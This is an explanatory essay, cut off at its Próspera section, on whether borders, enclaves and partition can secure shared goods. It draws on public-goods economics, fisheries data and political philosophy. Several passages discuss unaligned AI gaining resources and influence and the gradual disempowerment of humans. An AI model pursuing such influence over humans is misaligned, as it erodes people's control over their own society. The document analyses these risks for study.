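# Exit, partition and enclaves as ways to secure shared goods

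## Why a share of resources does not secure a shared good

A shared good is something that benefits many people at once and of which nobody has a private portion, such as clean air, peace or a stable climate. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) would add a society that humans still run. People differ in how much they want such a good and how much they would give up for it, so those who care most sometimes try to secure it by separating from the rest, either by founding a new state or by persuading a stronger neighbour to leave some area alone. Proposals for a future with very capable AI extend this idea to reserving Earth for humans and dividing outer space among groups with different values.

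The case for separation starts from the fact that a group cannot buy some goods for itself alone. Even a group that owned most of the world's farmland, factories and computers could not buy a better climate than its poorest neighbour gets.

### Four kinds of goods

Economists sort goods into four kinds by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival when one person's use of it leaves less for others. If Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally cannot eat it. A good is excludable when somebody can keep other people from using it, or "draw a fence around it", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* puts it. Paul Samuelson brought non-rivalry into modern economics in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added excludability in 1959.

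| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good: a film in a half-empty cinema |
| **Non-excludable** | Common-pool resource: fish in the open ocean | Public good: street lighting |

A cinema loses nothing by letting in one more viewer, but it can turn away anyone without a ticket. Nobody can keep every boat off the open ocean, and each catch leaves fewer fish for the rest. If Bob pays for a streetlight outside his house, he cannot stop Sally from walking home by it.

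Harms follow the same pattern. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, defines a public bad as something unwanted that affects many people at once, where one person's suffering does not reduce anyone else's. Air pollution is a public bad, and carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is a global one. A bad is excludable if people can protect themselves from it. Polio became excludable when researchers developed a vaccine. This kind of excludability matters for separation because a group that wants clean air wants to keep outsiders' smoke out, but seldom minds if outsiders breathe the clean air too.

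Excludability also changes over time. Radio broadcasts used to reach anyone with a receiver, until digital technology let broadcasters lock out people who had not paid. A car counts as a private good partly because locks are cheap and partly because the police pursue thieves. Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, treated both properties as matters of degree that depend on technology and institutions. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) develops this view, arguing that people can contest whether a good is public once somebody invents a workable way to exclude others from it. Hopes for separation depend on this, because a new border could change nothing if the laws of nature settled which goods are public.

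As long as a good remains public, everyone in range gets the same amount of it. People disagree about how much national defence they want, but the same army protects both pacifists and hawks, and nobody can "opt out", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it.

### The argument from resource shares

A well-known argument from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, seems to imply that a group with enough resources has little to fear. Its mathematical core is a short proof in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. The paper considers games in which each player picks an action and receives a nonnegative share, and the shares add up to one. The games are symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares and the other players' shares stay the same.

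Taylor showed that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total. If k = 100, for example, the coalition has 99% of the players and its opponents have 1%. The coalition splits into 99 groups, each as large as the opposing side. Each group chooses its actions independently, with the same probabilities that the opponents use. Since the game is symmetric, the opponents and the 99 groups each expect 1% of the total, so the coalition expects 99%. The coalition needs to know its opponents' strategy, but its groups need not coordinate with one another. The result holds whatever the unknown facts about the environment are.

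Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, applied this reasoning to a world in which some AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended. He argued that if such unaligned AI holds 1% of all resources and humans hold 99%, the humans can act as 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, copy whatever it does to gain influence, and expect to keep 99% of the influence over the long-run future. He meant flexible influence, which is useful for many different goals. His premise, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption, is that a group can copy any rival's way of gaining influence and so keep its share.

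The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. A coalition with 60% of the players can rely on only half the total, because k = 2 is the largest value that fits. In the discussion below Taylor's proof, a commenter pointed to games in which coalitions of nearly two thirds can get no more than half. Minorities have no general guarantee, so a small community cannot count on securing a share simply by playing well. Taylor describes a game in which the total goes to whoever picks the same action as most players. If a majority secretly agrees on one action out of a thousand, it will take nearly everything, since outsiders will almost never guess that action.

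Copying is also harder in practice than in the proof. The best way for an agent to gain resources depends on where it is and what it already has, and Taylor concedes that it is not obvious how to adapt one agent's strategy to another's circumstances. Christiano himself listed many ways the assumption could fail. But even if copying worked perfectly and every group kept its share forever, the problem with shared goods would remain.

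### From a share of influence to the state of the air

Taylor's theorem is about a total that the players divide, but everyone in a city breathes air with the same concentration of soot. Each group can raise or lower that concentration in proportion to the resources it holds, so holding 60% of the wealth does not secure air that is 60% clean, or a clean 60% of the air. If soot takes few resources to make and many to remove, a group with a small share can undo the work of a group with a large one. An AI system that does not breathe would have little reason to avoid making soot.

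Each person also has an incentive not to pay. Suppose a radio station costs 150 to build and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Each is better off paying nothing, whatever the other does, so the station is not built even though both want it.

Making one group richer at another's expense may not increase the supply of a public good. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, considered people who each divide their income between private goods and contributions to a single public good. He proved that moving income from one contributor to another leaves the total supply of the public good unchanged, because the person who gains a dollar gives a dollar more and the person who loses it gives a dollar less.

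A group whose share of wealth rises from 50% to 60% may get no more of a shared good. Suppose two groups have 100 units of wealth between them, and each group's welfare is its private spending multiplied by the two groups' total spending on clean air. Each group then gains by contributing to clean air until its private spending falls to that total. If wealth is split 50 to 50, each group contributes about 16.7 units, for a total of 33.3. If it is split 60 to 40, the richer group contributes about 26.7 and the poorer one about 6.7, and the total is still 33.3.

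Warr's result holds only if everyone affected by the transfer already contributes and nobody loses more than they were giving. In the example, these conditions fail once the richer group holds more than two thirds of the wealth. The poorer group then gives nothing, and the supply of clean air does rise with the richer group's share, but the richer group pays for all of it. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser described a similar imbalance between countries in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They argued that members of an alliance will spend too little on their common purpose and that the larger members will pay more than their proportional share, and they supported both claims with data from NATO and the United Nations.

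Suppose 100 groups have one unit of wealth each and the rule for welfare stays the same. If all 100 decide separately, they spend about one unit in total on the shared good. If 99 of them decide as a single bloc, for the benefit of all its members, the bloc spends 49.5 units and the remaining group spends nothing. This provides far more of the good, but the outsider keeps its whole unit while the average bloc member keeps half of one, so the outsider's share of the remaining wealth rises from 1% to about 2%.

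The majority can therefore act as it does in Taylor's proof, as 99 groups that each look after themselves, and keep its share while the shared good goes almost unsupplied. Or it can act together and give up part of its share to supply the good. Christiano expected that a human majority could do better by coordinating than by merely copying, and perhaps it could, but the good would then depend on coordination, which a large share of resources does not provide. A group willing to destroy something everyone values can also use the threat to bargain. Taylor's games exclude this because the total in them never shrinks.

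Christiano's model also converts influence into outcomes, treating 99% of the influence as worth roughly 99% of the best future that humans could have had. He has discussed the flaws in this step himself. The step would be sound if every powerful agent ended up running its own slice of the universe and nothing that happened in one slice mattered in another. The argument from shares takes this complete separation for granted, but somebody would have to bring it about.

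### Gradual disempowerment

The question became pressing because of a worry that AI could disempower people gradually, without any sudden attack. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today because they cannot run without them. Wages have made up about 60% of US national income for over a century, consumers account for around 70% of spending, and governments need taxpayers and officials. If AI replaces people in these roles, voting and consumer choice lose force, as does the implicit influence people have from being needed. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has little reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws and opinions in their favour. In the milder version, relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous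 but lose nearly all their influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) argue that the danger is that no single change looks catastrophic, and they recommend tracking how many humans remain in decision-making coalitions over time.

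A society that answers to humans is a shared good in the sense above, since no household can own a private portion of a responsive government. Giving every person a loyal AI assistant may therefore not be enough to secure it. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of the paper wrote that even fully aligned personal representatives would not necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour. One reason, according to *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, is that a corporation can build AI systems that share one aim and pool their information, whereas the assistants of a million individuals serve a million different sets of goals. Those individuals would be in the same position as the 99 separate groups, though with better advice.

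Not everybody accepts the worry. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts such scenarios, as a guess, at ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It adds that humans are selfish and often incompetent, and that handing decisions to aligned AI could turn out very well. The dispute is partly about forecasts and partly about what kind of society is worth having, and more evidence may never settle the second part. The two sides cannot both have what they want in one society, but they might if they formed separate ones.

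### Separation and what a border is supposed to do

Exit means leaving a political or economic order to live under another. The economist Albert Hirschman contrasted it with voice, which means staying and trying to change the order from within. According to a short Tufts University guide to his 1970 book *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, exit can also help those who stay, because departures signal that something is wrong. In the book, Hirschman traced an American fondness for exit from the first settlers' departure from Europe to the movement west, which the historian Frederick Jackson Turner had called a "gate of escape". Hirschman suspected that for large groups of people the chance to go west was more myth than reality. He also mentioned the destruction of Indian tribes, which shows that people who leave may settle on land where others already live.

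Partition means dividing a territory, or all the space that anyone can reach, so that each group governs its own part. An enclave is a protected area surrounded by a larger and usually stronger society that lives differently. Current proposals combine these ideas in three forms:

- An independent jurisdiction on Earth, with its own laws, gives people somewhere to exit to.
- A reserved area is an enclave for a way of life that would not survive open competition. The boldest versions keep the whole Earth, or a galaxy, for people who want no advanced AI.
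- A territory in space for each group is partition on the largest scale.

Exit, partition and enclaves all rely on the claim that a border turns a public good into a club good. For this to work, the border must let members exclude people who will not contribute, so that the community can make payment a condition of living there. It must also stop spillovers, which are effects of one group's actions that reach another without its consent. A frontier post can keep non-contributors out of a well-kept city, but it cannot protect the climate on one side from emissions on the other, because carbon dioxide mixes across the border. A human-run society lies somewhere between these cases, since a border can keep out machines more easily than it can keep out persuasion.

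Even a border that serves both purposes can leave the people outside it worse off. Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026), in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, ran a game with 7,504 participants in groups of four. Two players in each group received 120 units and two received 80. Over ten rounds, each player could save towards private protection, which cost 60 units, or help pay for protection for the whole group, which cost 160. Anyone without protection at the end lost all their remaining money. A group that funded only the common protection kept 240 units in total, while a group whose members all bought private protection kept 160. Richer players still bought private protection almost twice as often as poorer ones, and they put a smaller fraction of their money into the common fund. Inequality rose in every country, and the poorer players often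 ended up with no protection. It made no difference whether the rich had earned their larger sums in a task or won them in a lottery.

A ten-round laboratory game is very different from founding a country, and some real separatists are poor. Still, private protection in the game works much like a club good behind a border, and the people most able to afford the border are often those whose money the common solution needs. Anyone judging a separation has to consider how it affects the people who stay behind as well as those who leave.

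A designer first has to find out which harms threaten the good and how much of each would cross a given border. If a border would keep out enough of the harm, the designer can then choose among a jurisdiction, a reserved area and a territory in space, which differ in cost and in whose permission they need. The chosen territory also needs a defence against neighbours who may be richer or better armed. Some harms could spread through all reachable space, however far apart the groups live. The separated groups will need common rules for these harms and for everything else that still crosses the border.

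## Testing whether a border can contain the good

Before choosing a territory, a designer can put four questions to the good that the group wants to secure.

1. Can the group keep outsiders from using the good?
2. Can it keep them from damaging the good?
3. Can it supply the good alone?
4. Does the good survive being divided?

The people who use a shared good are not always the people who damage it. Suppose a village wants a dark night sky. Visitors who come to look at the stars take nothing from the villagers, so the village has to exclude non-payers only if it needs entrance fees. A floodlit town ten kilometres away spoils the view even if nobody there looks at the stars. With fish, however, every outsider who uses the stock also depletes it.

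Whether a group can supply a good alone depends on the good's value to that group and its full cost. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a good to pay for all of it. *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property*, a chapter published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives an example with two small-scale fishermen who each earn 10. Foreign trawlers will cut their incomes to 2 each unless somebody spends 4 lobbying the government to protect the inshore waters. Either man would pay the whole 4, because he would be left with 6 instead of 2, though he would rather the other paid. If the lobbying cost 9, neither would pay for it alone, but the two would still pay for it together. A group that separates from its neighbours loses their contributions, so it can lose a good that everybody in the old society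 wanted and could afford together.

Olson expected the party with the most at stake to provide the shared good. The FAO chapter disputes this for cases where one party can commit itself first. In one example, a rich farmer and a poor one depend on the same irrigation canal. The rich farmer has other assets and can let the canal decay, but the poor farmer has only his irrigated plots, so he ends up doing all the maintenance. The rich farmer has power over the poor one because he can do without the canal, and a group that can leave a country has the same kind of power over those who cannot.

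The fourth question is about goods that work only as a whole. A fence across a migration route may leave both sides without a herd, even if each looks after its half of the route perfectly.

### How large the unit should be

The benefits of many goods fade with distance instead of stopping at a border. Charles Tiebout, an economist better known for his model of how people choose among towns, gave the example of an air raid siren in *Economic Theory of Fiscal Decentralization*. A siren at Hollywood and Vine in Los Angeles protects people one block away better than people forty blocks away, and it does nothing for a resident of Bangor, Maine. Three economists worked out how large a unit should be for goods like this, each starting from a different part of the problem.

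James Buchanan's 1965 article on clubs started from membership. Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) explains his reasoning through a shared swimming pool. Each new member lowers everybody else's share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. Suppose the pool costs 10,000 a year and crowding costs each swimmer the equivalent of 1 per member. With n members, each bears 10,000/n + n, which reaches its minimum of 200 at 100 members. If a larger pool cost 16,000 and halved the crowding, the best membership would be about 179, and each member would bear a total of about 179. The club therefore has to choose its membership and its facilities together.

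Buchanan's answer implies that a good without crowding is best shared by everybody. An army that protects a whole territory costs each taxpayer less whenever another joins, so defence is expensive per taxpayer in a small breakaway community. A club must also be able to exclude non-members, and its calculation leaves out anything they do at home. Buchanan's approach therefore answers the first question well but barely addresses the second.

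*The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (Olson, 1969) examines the match between a government's territory and the reach of its policies. Feld's *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures* summarises Olson's idea that the same people should benefit from a public service, pay for it and decide on it. If the territory is too small, outsiders enjoy the service without paying, and the government supplies too little of it. If the territory is too large, people who get nothing from the service have to help pay for it and may vote it down.

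Different goods cover areas of different sizes, which is a problem for separatists. A siren serves a neighbourhood, but managing a river involves its whole basin, and keeping the climate stable involves the whole planet. Olson's principle therefore supports many overlapping governments, whereas a new state has a single border for every good. A designer has to test that border separately for each good, and it will usually pass for some and fail for others.

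Wallace Oates added differences in taste with his 1972 decentralization theorem. It applies to a good whose effects stop at the local boundary and which costs the same whoever supplies it. If each local government chooses the best level for its own residents, they do at least as well as they would under a central government that supplies one uniform level everywhere. This is because a local government can always choose the uniform level, so it will depart from it only when its residents gain.

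The theorem assumes that there are no spillovers and that a central government must treat everyone alike. Oates defended the second assumption by arguing that local governments know more about local tastes and costs. Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, kept that assumption but allowed spillovers, modelling two regions that each benefit from a fraction of what the other spends on a public good. More spillover can at first strengthen the case for separate decisions, because under some tastes the separate regions spend more in total than the centre would. But there is a single level of spillover above which the regions do better under the common rule than apart.

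### A worked example with two groups

The same approach works for harms. Suppose two groups, A and B, each decide how much to do of something profitable but dirty or dangerous, with A choosing level a and B choosing level b. A gains 10a − a²/2, so the first unit is worth almost 10, later units are worth less, and beyond 10 units there is nothing more to gain. B's gain has the same form.

Group A is cautious and loses 8 for every unit of harm that reaches it, while group B loses 1. Each group suffers all the harm from its own activity and a fraction s, the spillover rate, of the harm from its neighbour's. The spillover rate is 0 if the border stops all of the neighbour's harm and 1 if it stops none.

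- A's welfare is 10a − a²/2 − 8(a + sb).
- B's welfare is 10b − b²/2 − (b + sa).

If the groups decide separately, each expands until the benefit of one more unit equals the harm that unit does to the group itself. For A this means 10 − a = 8, so a = 2. For B it means 10 − b = 1, so b = 9. Neither choice depends on s, because a group's own choice doesn't change the harm it receives from its neighbour. A's net benefit is then 20 − 2 − 8(2 + 9s) = 2 − 72s, and B's is 90 − 40.5 − (9 + 2s) = 40.5 − 2s.

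With a perfect border, A is better off by 2 than if neither group had the activity. That gain disappears once s, the share of the harm that crosses the border, reaches 2/72, or about 3%, so a border that stops 97% of the harm leaves A no better off than it would be without the activity.

The alternative is a common rule that sets the same level x for both groups. Their total welfare is then 20x − x² − 9(1 + s)x, which is highest at x = 5.5 − 4.5s, where it equals x². At this level, A always loses, getting −x(0.75 + 5.75s), while B gets x(6.25 + 1.25s).

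| Spillover rate | A apart | A under the rule | B apart | B under the rule | Total apart | Total under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | −4.1 | 40.5 | 34.4 | 42.5 | 30.3 |
| 10% | −5.2 | −6.7 | 40.3 | 32.2 | 35.1 | 25.5 |
| 20% | −12.4 | −8.7 | 40.1 | 29.9 | 27.7 | 21.2 |
| 50% | −34.0 | −11.8 | 39.5 | 22.3 | 5.5 | 10.6 |
| 100% | −70.0 | −6.5 | 38.5 | 7.5 | −31.5 | 1.0 |

A is indifferent between separation and the common rule when 2 − 72s = −x(0.75 + 5.75s). Substituting for x gives 25.875s² + 43.75s = 6.125, so s is about 13%. The two groups' combined welfare is the same under both arrangements when 42.5 − 74s = (5.5 − 4.5s)², which gives an s of about 38%. When s is between these values, A prefers the common rule, but separation produces higher combined welfare.

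B prefers separation at every spillover rate. If harm mixes completely and both groups live under the common rule, a perfect border would raise A's welfare by 8.5 and B's by 33. The careless group may therefore want to separate more, since the rule restrains it more. With a perfect border, the total gain from separating is 12.25, a quarter of the squared difference between the rates at which the two groups mind the harm, 8 and 1. If those rates were 5 and 4, the gain would be only 0.25, so groups that nearly agree have little reason to set up a border.

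The 38% figure depends heavily on using a crude common rule, which makes A do more than it wants and B do less. A ceiling of 9 − 8s would restrain B and let A stay at 2, and it would do better in total than separate decisions at any spillover rate above zero. The groups might also reach a similar result by bargaining. But the ceiling hardly helps A keep its surplus, which still disappears at about 3%, because B gains so much from the activity that the best ceiling stays high.

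The model has only one neighbour. If A had ten neighbours like B, a spillover rate of about 0.3% from each would eliminate its surplus. The model also assumes that harm is proportional, so 3% of the activity's effects do 3% of the damage. That may be reasonable for soot, but a disease can keep spreading after it crosses a border, so a tiny leak can do nearly all the damage. Nobody in the model moves, trades or pays for the border, and everybody knows s, which in practice somebody has to measure for each harm. The method for finding A's limit does carry over to other cases. The limit is what the group gains from living in its own way divided by the damage it would suffer if everything crossed, which here is 2 divided by 72.

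### The 200-mile zones at sea

The largest enclosure of a commons happened at sea. Between 1973 and 1982, a UN conference on the law of the sea gave coastal states exclusive rights to the fish, oil, gas and minerals within 200 nautical miles (about 370 kilometres) of their shores. These exclusive economic zones cover roughly 39% of the ocean's surface and supply more than 95% of the world's marine catch. They are a good test of the first question because they can't be fenced and a patrol boat may be days away.

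Englander (2019), in *Property rights and the protection of global marine resources*, compared fishing just inside and just outside the outer boundaries of countries' 200-mile zones. The 200-mile width is a historical accident, so the water should be the same on both sides, and Englander found no jump in depth, surface temperature or plankton growth at the line. A jump in fishing would therefore have to come from the law. He studied only boundaries with the high seas, the waters beyond any country's zone, and divided the 50 kilometres on either side into bands one kilometre wide. One dataset tracked boats by their transponders from 2012 to 2016. The other used satellites to detect brightly lit fishing boats, mostly after squid, at night in 2017.

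Total fishing was 75% lower just inside the zones than just outside, and fishing by foreign boats without permission to fish in the nearest zone was 81% lower. Domestic boats fished 43% more just inside the line, and foreign boats with permission fished 25% more. Englander found that the result was not explained by boats switching off their transponders near the line, or by boats moving to just outside it, which would inflate the contrast.

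A line in open water can keep people out, though not everywhere. Englander's thesis, *Empirical Essays on Natural Resource Exploitation* (2021), breaks this deterrent effect down by region. Ten regions, belonging to Argentina, Iceland, Norway, Peru and a few others, account for 97% of it. Another 56 show small effects and 112 show none, although 29 of those had too little foreign fishing near the line to measure. The effect is concentrated where plankton growth is highest and the fish are therefore probably most valuable. This fits the idea that states patrol a boundary when the catch is worth protecting, though Englander inferred the enforcement from the boats' behaviour rather than observing it.

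Most African coastal countries ban industrial vessels from a strip of inshore water to reserve it for small-scale fishers. In *Deterring Industrial Vessels from African Coastal Fisheries*, Agarwal and Englander used radar data, which also detect ships that aren't broadcasting their position, and found that only 6 of 20 countries kept the industrial vessels out. The abstract for a 2025 seminar at EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, gives a rough estimate that the amount of fish and the small-scale catch each rose by 6% in the median country that succeeded.

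A boundary can draw people towards the thing it protects. Peru's regulator closes patches of sea for three to five days when boats report catching many young anchoveta, a small fish whose stock suffers if boats take it before it breeds. Englander studied 410 of these closures between 2017 and 2019 and estimated that they raised the catch of young fish by 50%. Every captain learned from the announcements where the anchoveta were, and boats then fished there before the closure began and after it ended, as well as just outside the closed area. Boats that had fished in the area the day before hardly changed their catch of young fish, while the others increased theirs by 87.5%. Anyone designing a reserve needs to think as much about the strip just outside the boundary as about the land or water inside it.

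### Fish that cross the lines

Excluding boats from a country's fishing zone does not stop fish from leaving it. *Timing and magnitude of climate-driven range shifts* (Palacios-Abrantes, 2022) reports an estimate that 633 exploited marine species live across the borders between countries' zones, or 67% of the harvested species and groups that researchers had identified. It also cites work showing that species in shared stocks are mostly in worse condition than those in stocks contained within one zone. A country that spares shared fish leaves more for its neighbours to catch, so it has the same reason to withhold its contribution as Bob and Sally had with the radio station.

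A border that contains a fish stock when it is drawn may not contain it thirty years later, because the warming ocean is also moving the fish. *Climate change drives shifts in straddling fish stocks in the world's ocean* identified 347 stocks that live partly in national zones and partly on the high seas. It projects that at least 37% of them will shift between the two by 2030 and at least 54% by 2050, whichever climate scenario comes true. Most of the shifts will be towards the high seas, where management is harder and overfishing is more likely, according to Mongabay's *Climate change is driving fish stocks from countries' waters* (2025).

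Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic are a current example. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reports that Russia gave itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes for 2026, or 22.5% of the total allowable catch. That implies a total of about 300,000 tonnes. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which gives governments scientific advice on fishing, had recommended a total of just over 174,000 tonnes.

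In August 2026 the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission capped Russia's mackerel catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes. It also barred other members' vessels from refuelling or taking fish from boats that carry mackerel caught above the cap. The commission cannot fence off the high seas, but its members control some of the services a fishing fleet needs there. This kind of exclusion works only while the members agree and the excluded fleet cannot get those services elsewhere.

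*North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) reports that ICES advises a catch of just under 352,000 tonnes for 2027, double its previous figure, because the spawning stock has risen back above its precautionary limit. *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) describes the recommendation for the same year as an 11% cut. Both can be right if the cut is relative to what fleets currently catch, which would be about 395,000 tonnes, more than twice what ICES had advised for 2026.

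Strong (2026), in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, reported that British fishermen and processors welcomed the higher figure and called for a wider international agreement. Five days later, Sturgeon (2026), in *Retailers Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing*, reported that European supermarkets wanted a long-term solution for mackerel and herring. Disagreement among users evidently does not always make a shared stock collapse. Still, after more than forty years of exclusive zones, these countries have to negotiate the mackerel catch much as they would without them, and they may fail to agree.

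### Goods that consist in being shared

Better patrols would help with fish and better filters with soot, but neither would help with a good that people can only have together, such as a common language or culture. The philosopher Charles Taylor called these irreducibly social goods, since nobody can enjoy a conversation or a tradition by holding a private piece of it. If half the speakers of a language leave and stop talking to the rest, those who stay lose half the people they could talk to, even though no harm crosses the border and no outsider takes anything.

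Such a good can pass the first three of the four questions and fail the fourth, though the failure can be partial. A culture of ten million people may do almost as well with five million, and a group that keeps up trade, travel and marriage across the new border loses less than one that seals itself off. A society that humans run can probably survive at a smaller size too, as long as it can defend and feed itself. But the unity of humanity cannot, because it means that all people belong to one community, and a community of half of them is a different thing, however united it is.

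One reply to the objection that separation would damage human unity is that people already live in about two hundred states, and many of them still think of humanity as one. If unity means common descent, or being able to meet and talk, political borders take little away from it. If it means a common government, humanity has never had one, and separation would only give up the hope of it. The objection has more force against plans that would end contact for good, or let groups change until they no longer recognised one another. A designer therefore has to ask what people who value unity mean by it, since a border that people can cross may satisfy some of them.

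Departure can also harm people who never agreed to it. Those who leave may have decided that the common culture was worth giving up, but their choice also imposes that loss on those who stay. Sealing the border more tightly makes this loss worse, whereas it reduces the harm from pollution.

### Preferences about what others do at home

Some people want nobody anywhere to be tortured. A border can protect them from being tortured themselves and keep them from hearing it happen to others, but it does not give them what they want if people are still tortured on the other side.

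To include this kind of concern in the worked example, suppose A loses k for every unit of activity that B carries on at home, whether or not any of the harm crosses the border. B chooses 9 units, so A's welfare becomes 2 − 72s − 9k. Even with a perfect border (s = 0), A's surplus is gone once k reaches 2/9, about 3% of the 8 that A loses when a unit of harm reaches it. Concern for what happens abroad therefore acts like a spillover that no border can reduce.

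Economists met a domestic version of this problem when they debated who should pay for poor relief. *New Federalism*, an article in the *Cato Journal*, sets out the argument that people care about poverty throughout their country, not only in their own town. Helping the poor in one place therefore benefits everyone who cares about them, wherever they live, and so has some of the properties of a public good. A town that funds relief bears the whole cost of something that people elsewhere also value, which is a reason for the national government to fund at least a basic level. If the country split in two, people would still care about poverty across the new border, but they would no longer share a government that could fund relief on both sides.

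How much such people lose from separation depends on exactly what they want. Someone who wants as little torture as possible cares about the total amount, which need not rise when the world is divided into more territories, whereas someone who wants none needs every territory to forbid it. If each of 100 independent territories had a 1% chance of allowing torture, the chance that none did would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The chances would not be independent in practice, since territories copy one another, but a guarantee that has to hold everywhere still gets harder to keep as the number of separate governments grows.

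One response is to disregard such preferences. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called a preference about what other people should have or do "external", and argued that counting it can amount to denying those people equal standing. His argument is persuasive when one group objects to another's religion or sexual customs, because the groups separated so that each could live as it likes. It is much weaker when people object to torture on behalf of a victim who did not choose the territory's laws and may be unable to leave. Whether a preference is meddling or a defence of somebody's basic interests therefore depends largely on whether the people affected consent and can leave. A designer who accepts that distinction will need some rules that bind every territory, and someone with the power to enforce them across borders.

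## Setting up an independent jurisdiction on Earth

When the benefits of a shared good stay within a border, people can choose how much of it they get by choosing where to live. A family willing to pay higher taxes for better schools can move to a town that has both. If no suitable town exists, a group can try to found one.

### Voting with one's feet

Samuelson had argued that no market could supply public goods well, because people gain by pretending not to want them. Tiebout answered in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) that people reveal what they want from local government when they move house.

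Tiebout's model rests on seven assumptions. Households move freely, know what every town taxes and provides, and have many towns to choose from. They live on dividends, so nobody has to stay near a job. Public services in one town neither help nor harm other towns. Each town has an ideal size, like Buchanan's swimming club, and it recruits people when below that size and discourages them when above it. Under these conditions, people move to towns where others share their preferences, and each town supplies what its residents want. The assumption about dividends is the biggest concern for anyone founding a small jurisdiction, since few people can afford to live where they can't find work.

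Truman Bewley tried to turn Tiebout's argument into a theorem in 1981 and found that it mostly fails. In some of his examples, no stable arrangement exists. In others, a stable arrangement leaves everybody worse off than they could be. Suppose 200 families want a school in a minority language, the school needs 50 families, and ten towns have 20 of these families each. Together the families could fill four schools. But a family that moves alone only raises another town's number to 21, so nobody moves and no school opens.

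Bewley could prove the result only in narrow cases, where there are at least as many towns as kinds of people and the cost of services rises in proportion to the number of users. Such services are close to private goods. An army doesn't fit this description at all, but schools, clinics and courts roughly do, so moving is a reasonable way to choose them.

### Communities under a common authority

The philosopher Robert Nozick made free movement the basis of a political ideal in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined that each person could create a world by thinking of it, and that everyone in that world could leave for a world of their own. A world lasts only if none of its members would rather be in another world that would also last. Nobody could exploit the other members for long, because those members would imagine the same world without the exploiter and go there. Each member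 therefore gets roughly what their presence is worth to the rest.

Nozick proposed a framework for the real world in which people may form any community, including a communist or a strictly religious one, and may impose rules inside it that he would not let a state impose on everybody. He admitted that real communities interfere with each other, that finding out about them takes effort, and that some would hide the alternatives from their children. His framework therefore includes a central authority to settle disputes and protect the right to leave, and he thought a minimal state would be enough for this.

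The blogger Scott Alexander gave the authority more duties in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He imagined a sea of empty islands where anyone could start a society. A central government, UniGov, stops the islands from attacking one another and deals with spillovers such as pollution and disease. It also protects islands that want to keep out others' media. Above all, it enforces the right to leave. Because children have not chosen their island, UniGov makes sure they hear about the others.

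UniGov, the government over all the islands in Alexander's Archipelago, could enforce the rules against torture that some people want to apply everywhere. But it must be stronger than any island, and no islander can move out of its reach. Archipelago therefore turns many public goods into club goods but leaves one large public good, a decent UniGov, which people can secure only through the ordinary politics they hoped to escape. Alexander also assumes empty islands, which real founders don't have.

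### The people who stay behind

Hirschman began *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* by asking why Nigeria's railways didn't improve when lorries were taking their business, even for groundnuts that travelled hundreds of miles. He argued that the customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries, while the public treasury covered the losses. The managers therefore had little reason to fear either lost revenue or angry customers. He saw the same danger when a state school declines, because the first parents to leave are those who care most about quality and would have fought to improve it.

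But exit can also help reform. It puts pressure on an organisation that depends on the people who leave, especially if some leave early and others wait, because the managers then get both a warning and time to recover. Complaints also carry more weight when they come from people who could leave, and loyalty keeps people in place long enough to complain. People who leave may still be affected by how their old country supplies a public good that reaches across the border, as when a family moves downwind of its former city and so has good reason to keep campaigning about the smoke.

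Hirschman returned to the subject in a 1993 essay on East Germany. For decades the departure of critics to the West had weakened the opposition at home. But in 1989 tens of thousands of people left within a few months, and seeing them leave helped prompt those who stayed to protest in the streets.

Separation therefore does the most harm to those who stay when the likely reformers leave and the old government doesn't need them. If gradual disempowerment happened, a government funded by taxes from AI companies would be in much the same position as the Nigerian railways, and might be glad to see its critics leave.

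### Próspera

Founders have to find a legal basis and a host state, decide whom to let in, and raise revenue. Próspera, a semi-autonomous zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, had an unusually elaborate legal basis but still ran into trouble.

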